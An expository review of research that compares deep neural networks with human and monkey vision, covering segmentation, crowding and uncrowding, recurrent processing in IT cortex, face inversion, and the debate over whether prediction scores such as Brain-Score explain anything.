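Researchers have mostly treated differences between networks and people as evidence against networks as models of human vision. Lonnqvist and colleagues propose treating networks as another visual species and studying the differences for their own sake. A mantis is a poor model of a monkey, but its unusual way of judging depth showed that stereo vision can work without matching patterns of light and dark.

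If some system can do a task without a mechanism, the task doesn't require that mechanism, as with feedback and the same-different problems. A system that has the mechanism may still need it for another task, or because of limits that other systems don't share. If one system succeeds where another fails, some difference between them must explain it, but they usually differ in so many ways that the result is only a clue to which difference matters.

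Lonnqvist and colleagues apply this reasoning to vision research. For half a century, separate groups of scientists studied shape, colour and motion, on the unspoken assumption that a visual system has to solve each of these problems to recognise objects well. Networks recognise objects without being trained on most of these problems. Lonnqvist and colleagues go too far when they add that networks apparently manage without shape, since later tests showed that networks rely heavily on the shapes of an object's parts. But they are right to ask how many of the processes that scientists have studied in people are necessary for recognising objects.

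Comparing networks with people can also raise questions about people. Networks often learn rules that work only on images like those in their training set, which engineers regard as a fault. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that people who practise a fine visual judgement can also learn something very specific. They suggest asking how far people overfit, and whether overfitting is always a fault in a system with so many connections.

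### Recognising objects without separating them first

Segmentation means working out which parts of an image belong to which object. Vision scientists disagreed about whether it has to come before recognition. One reason to think it does is that the edges of a cup are hard to interpret if they are mixed up with the edges of the plates around it. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues, networks such as AlexNet and VGG settled the question, because they name objects accurately without having been given a segmentation stage or taught where objects end.

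This shows only that recognition can work without a separate stage built for segmentation. A network may still learn to do some segmentation. In the transformer that Lepori and colleagues studied, most of the early attention heads passed information between patches of the same object.

The proof also covers only the task the networks did, which was to name the main object in a photograph. The background often helps with that task, so there is little reason to remove it, but someone who wants to pick up a cup has to know where its edge is.

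The proof also does not show how primates recognise objects. In *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes*, Xin, Yan and Li (2025) had monkeys distinguish figures from their backgrounds using several kinds of cue, and compared their behaviour and V1 activity before and after silencing V4. They found that V4 normally strengthens some V1 responses and weakens others, mostly in the later part of the response, and concluded that this feedback is essential for grouping and segmentation. Silencing V4 also cuts off its signals to later areas, so the change in behaviour could have more than one cause. The change in V1 is better evidence of feedback, because V1 comes before V4 in the visual pathway.

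Networks can also use feedback to separate an object from its background. *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation in a model of the ventral stream* (2025) describes a network with a second pathway that carries signals backwards, which can pick out an object hidden in a dense texture. As in monkeys, its V1 units first respond to the image, then respond more strongly to the figure than to the background, and only later show the effect of attention. The attention effect was stronger than in real V1.

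### When more clutter helps

Crowding occurs when nearby objects, called flankers, make a target seen out of the corner of the eye harder to identify. According to a rule of thumb called Bouma's law, flankers do this only if their distance from the target is less than about half the target's distance from the centre of gaze. For a target 10 degrees from the centre, flankers would have to be within about 5 degrees of it.

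Extra flankers sometimes help, although by this reasoning they should make things worse or, if they are far enough away, make no difference. *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people see two short vertical lines, one above the other and slightly out of line, and have to say which way the lower one is shifted. This is easy when the lines are alone and much harder when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares on either side of the first makes the task easier again, an effect called uncrowding. Replacing some of those added squares with stars makes it hard again. The square around the lines is the same each time, so people's perception of the lines must depend on the arrangement of the whole row.

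Networks that pool neighbouring signals have trouble with this. If a unit averages a signal of 1 from the lines with signals of 0 from n flankers, the result is 1 / (n + 1), which falls from a half with one flanker to a quarter with three. If the unit keeps only the strongest signal, another flanker may hide the lines but can't bring them back. Later layers could in principle recover the lines from whatever information survives, but the feedforward networks that Doerig and colleagues tested didn't.

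They then tried capsule networks, which can group features and segment objects. A capsule is a group of units that together represent a thing and its properties, such as its position and angle. Each lower capsule predicts what the higher capsules should contain, and the network repeatedly strengthens the connections whose predictions agree. Suppose a tilted triangle and a tilted rectangle could together form either a house or a boat. If the triangle's capsule predicts an upside-down house and the rectangle's predicts one that is only tilted, but both predict a boat at the same tilt, the network strengthens their connections to the boat capsule and represents the shapes as a boat.

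Doerig and colleagues trained ten capsule networks on pictures of either the two lines or a group of identical shapes, never both. When tested on both together, the networks showed crowding with one flanker and usually showed uncrowding with several identical ones. With one square, the lines and the square tended to end up in the same capsule, which can't represent both well. With five squares, the outputs of many lower capsules agreed on a group of squares, so the squares went to a capsule of their own and stopped interfering with the lines. This explanation also fits the exceptions, in which some networks showed uncrowding with alternating stars and diamonds, apparently because they couldn't tell the two shapes apart and treated them all as one group.

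The researchers also replaced the capsules with an ordinary layer, a layer with sideways connections, or a layer with feedback, keeping the number of units and the training the same. None of these networks showed uncrowding, so feedback alone was not enough to produce it.

Because the capsules need several rounds to reach agreement, Doerig and colleagues also tested how timing affects people. They showed people the two lines for 20 to 640 milliseconds, between either a pair of longer lines or a pair of boxes. The boxes interfered when the view was brief, but people improved when they had more than about 100 milliseconds. They improved much less with the longer lines, though these were identical to the nearest edges of the boxes. The capsule networks showed the same difference as the number of rounds rose from one to eight.

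These results are good evidence that a grouping stage can produce uncrowding, but they don't show that one is necessary. The researchers had also taught the capsule networks which shapes form groups, and the networks were too slow to train on ImageNet, so nobody knew whether they would learn human-like groups from photographs. The networks that failed might still succeed with different training. In the earlier work on same-different judgements, a different kind of training enabled a design that had seemed incapable to do the task.

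Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that any good recognition system must cope with clutter, so researchers should reject a model that doesn't show crowding and uncrowding. That is reasonable for a model of human vision. But ordinary networks recognise objects in cluttered photographs without uncrowding, so by the visual-species argument, recognition doesn't require it. Uncrowding may instead come from the way people deal with clutter when they can't process everything in detail.

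Lonnqvist and colleagues are more cautious about visual illusions. Some networks are susceptible to certain illusions but not others, and which illusions these are differs between networks. People also vary, and how strongly someone sees one illusion is a poor guide to how strongly they see another. Until researchers know which illusions reflect something important about human vision, a network's failure to see one is hard to interpret.

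### Does recognition need feedback?

Researchers knew about crowding in humans before they looked for it in networks. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) started instead with a network's failures, which they used to find images for which monkeys might need recurrence. Recurrent signals travel back to earlier visual areas or sideways within the same area.

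Two monkeys saw 1,320 images for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects had appeared. The researchers compared the monkeys with AlexNet, which has no recurrence, using a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An observer who answers "bear" to 84% of bears and 16% of other objects has a d′ of about 2, while one who answers "bear" to 60% of bears and 40% of other objects has a d′ of about 0.5. The monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's on 266 "challenge" images and within 0.4 of AlexNet's on 149 "control" images.

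Kar and colleagues recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. They trained a decoder to identify the object from each 10 milliseconds of activity, and noted when its accuracy first matched the monkeys'. This typically happened 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image appeared.

Neurons in IT cortex began responding to the challenge images at almost exactly the same time as to the other set, so signals arriving later don't explain the delay. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds when the researchers equalised basic properties such as brightness and contrast, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without doing the task.

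AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the early responses of neurons in the monkeys' IT cortex, but less than 20% later on, when the answers to many challenge images emerged. Networks with more than twenty layers predicted the late responses somewhat better and solved more of the challenge images, which makes sense because extra layers can perform the same computations as recurrence. IT cortex took even longer to solve the images that these deeper networks still got wrong.

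A delay is consistent with recurrence but doesn't prove it, so Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate Ventral Stream*, used a drug to silence parts of an area near the front of the brain that might send signals back to IT cortex. The IT code got worse after about 150 milliseconds, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the images that IT cortex solves late. Their IT activity and behaviour also became more like those of feedforward networks, which lack feedback. This is the most convincing of the three results because it came from silencing a suspected source of feedback.

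IT activity changed in the drug experiment, which would be odd if the frontal area only read the answer from IT cortex. Wehrheim and Kar (2026), in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral Stream*, recorded from both areas in two monkeys. Activity in the frontal area accounted for about 10% of IT responses, and considerably more for images that IT cortex solved late. Decoders did worse, especially on those late images, when the researchers removed the part of IT activity that could be predicted from frontal activity. This analysis can't show the direction of influence by itself, because the results would look similar whichever area sent the shared information. Together with the drug experiment, it supports the view that the frontal area helps to refine the code.

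*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) reports that recurrent activity in people first changes early visual cortex and then a later area that responds to objects, where the features become more complex.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, found little support for the idea that networks need recurrence to become more human-like. They tested people and 15 networks on objects that were partly covered, cut away, surrounded by clutter or scrambled. People saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed on half of the trials by a meaningless pattern, which is thought to disrupt recurrent processing. The pattern reduced people's accuracy on the hard kinds of image but not reliably on the easy ones, so people probably use recurrence for the hard ones.

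Bigger networks were more accurate, but once the researchers took size into account, recurrence made no reliable difference to accuracy. Bigger networks also matched people better on which kinds of image were hard, with or without recurrence. Among recurrent networks, however, the bigger ones were worse at matching which objects people confused with each other.

Fifteen networks is a small sample, and the recurrence in them may be too simple to resemble the brain's. But the result fits Kar and colleagues' finding about deeper networks. Recognising these images seems to take a certain number of processing steps. An artificial network can get these steps from extra layers, while a brain with a limited number of areas can reuse the areas it has.

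### Why are upside-down faces hard to recognise?

Faces are much harder to recognise upside down, and the difference is larger than for most other objects. Some psychologists took this inversion effect as a sign that the brain has special machinery for faces, while others attributed it to experience. Experiments on adults can hardly separate these explanations, because nearly everyone has spent a lifetime telling upright faces apart.

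Researchers can choose how a network is trained. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition* (2023), Dobs, Yuan and colleagues trained convolutional networks on different tasks and tested them on upright and inverted faces. Networks trained to tell individual people apart showed a human-like inversion effect, but networks trained to recognise objects did not, even when their training included as many faces and taught them to detect faces. The effect therefore depended on learning to tell faces apart, not just on seeing them.

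A network trained to distinguish car models also did worse on upside-down cars, so the effect wasn't specific to faces. A network trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones.

The inversion effect is weak evidence for special machinery, because a general-purpose network develops it when trained on the right task. People may not acquire it the same way, since evolution could have built in some of what the networks had to learn, and the result would look the same in an adult. The experiment tests only whether the task and ordinary learning would be enough to produce the effect.

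### Is a good prediction an explanation?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object to the common claim that networks are the best models of human vision. They say the claim rests mostly on prediction scores, and that networks account for almost no findings from psychology. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in completely different ways.

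A network could match brain recordings closely while relying on different features from the brain. Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs, placed so that their positions gave away the category, and trained networks that came to rely on them. Suppose that in a monkey's IT cortex, the distance between cars and trucks is 1, between trucks and faces 3, and between cars and faces 4. If the patches for cars, trucks and faces sit at positions 0, 1 and 4 along a line, the distances between them match the monkey's exactly. A network that represents only the patch's position would then get a perfect score on representational similarity analysis, which compares these distances. With suitably placed patches, the real networks matched macaque IT cortex about as well as networks trained on the ordinary photographs did. Linear prediction also improved when the patches were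 present, wherever they were.

Bowers and colleagues also think the scores rest on too little data. When they wrote, Brain-Score's comparison with IT cortex used recordings from only three monkeys. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings and below 110th on another. The rankings also include only models that can process photographs, which leaves out some psychological theories that explain many experiments.

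They propose controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of the images and check whether people and the network respond to the change in the same way. They also doubt that training networks to classify objects is the right starting point, since evolution shaped human vision under many pressures and people use it for much more than naming things.

In *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, replied that Bowers and colleagues criticise networks without offering a better model, and that a separate model for each effect would fragment the field. They want models that can process any image, judged on a shared and growing set of tests. They are right that a theory of vision should eventually apply to ordinary photographs. But the best available model may still use a different strategy from humans, and more tests help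 only if they can distinguish between strategies.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023) that the failure of one network refutes that network, not the whole approach, and that such failures drive progress. Uncrowding is a good example, since feedforward networks failed and a network with a grouping stage did better. But if researchers can answer every failure by building another network, the approach as a whole makes no predictions, and only particular networks can explain anything.

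The experiments on crowding and faces are also controlled experiments of the kind that Bowers and colleagues ask for. Researchers changed the flankers and the network's design in the crowding experiments, and the training task in the face experiments. Kar and colleagues did use a prediction score, but they learned most from when it fell and for which images. Bowers and colleagues are right that a high score doesn't show a shared strategy, and Avitan and Golan's simulations, where the best-fitting network was often the wrong one, support this. But the criticism is much weaker against studies that use networks as experimental subjects.

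Controlled experiments can mislead too, as those with cue-conflict images and closed contours did. Researchers designed both sets of images to test a hypothesis, and it still took further experiments to find the flaws.

Part of the disagreement is about how researchers use the results. Geirhos and colleagues designed their tests with 17 kinds of altered image to compare conditions. Brain-Score includes these tests, but a network's overall rank depends on the average. Suppose people name 95% of photographs and 90% of line drawings correctly, while one network scores 95% and 40% and another scores 70% and 65%. Both networks average 67.5%, but only the second loses as little accuracy as people do when colour and texture disappear.
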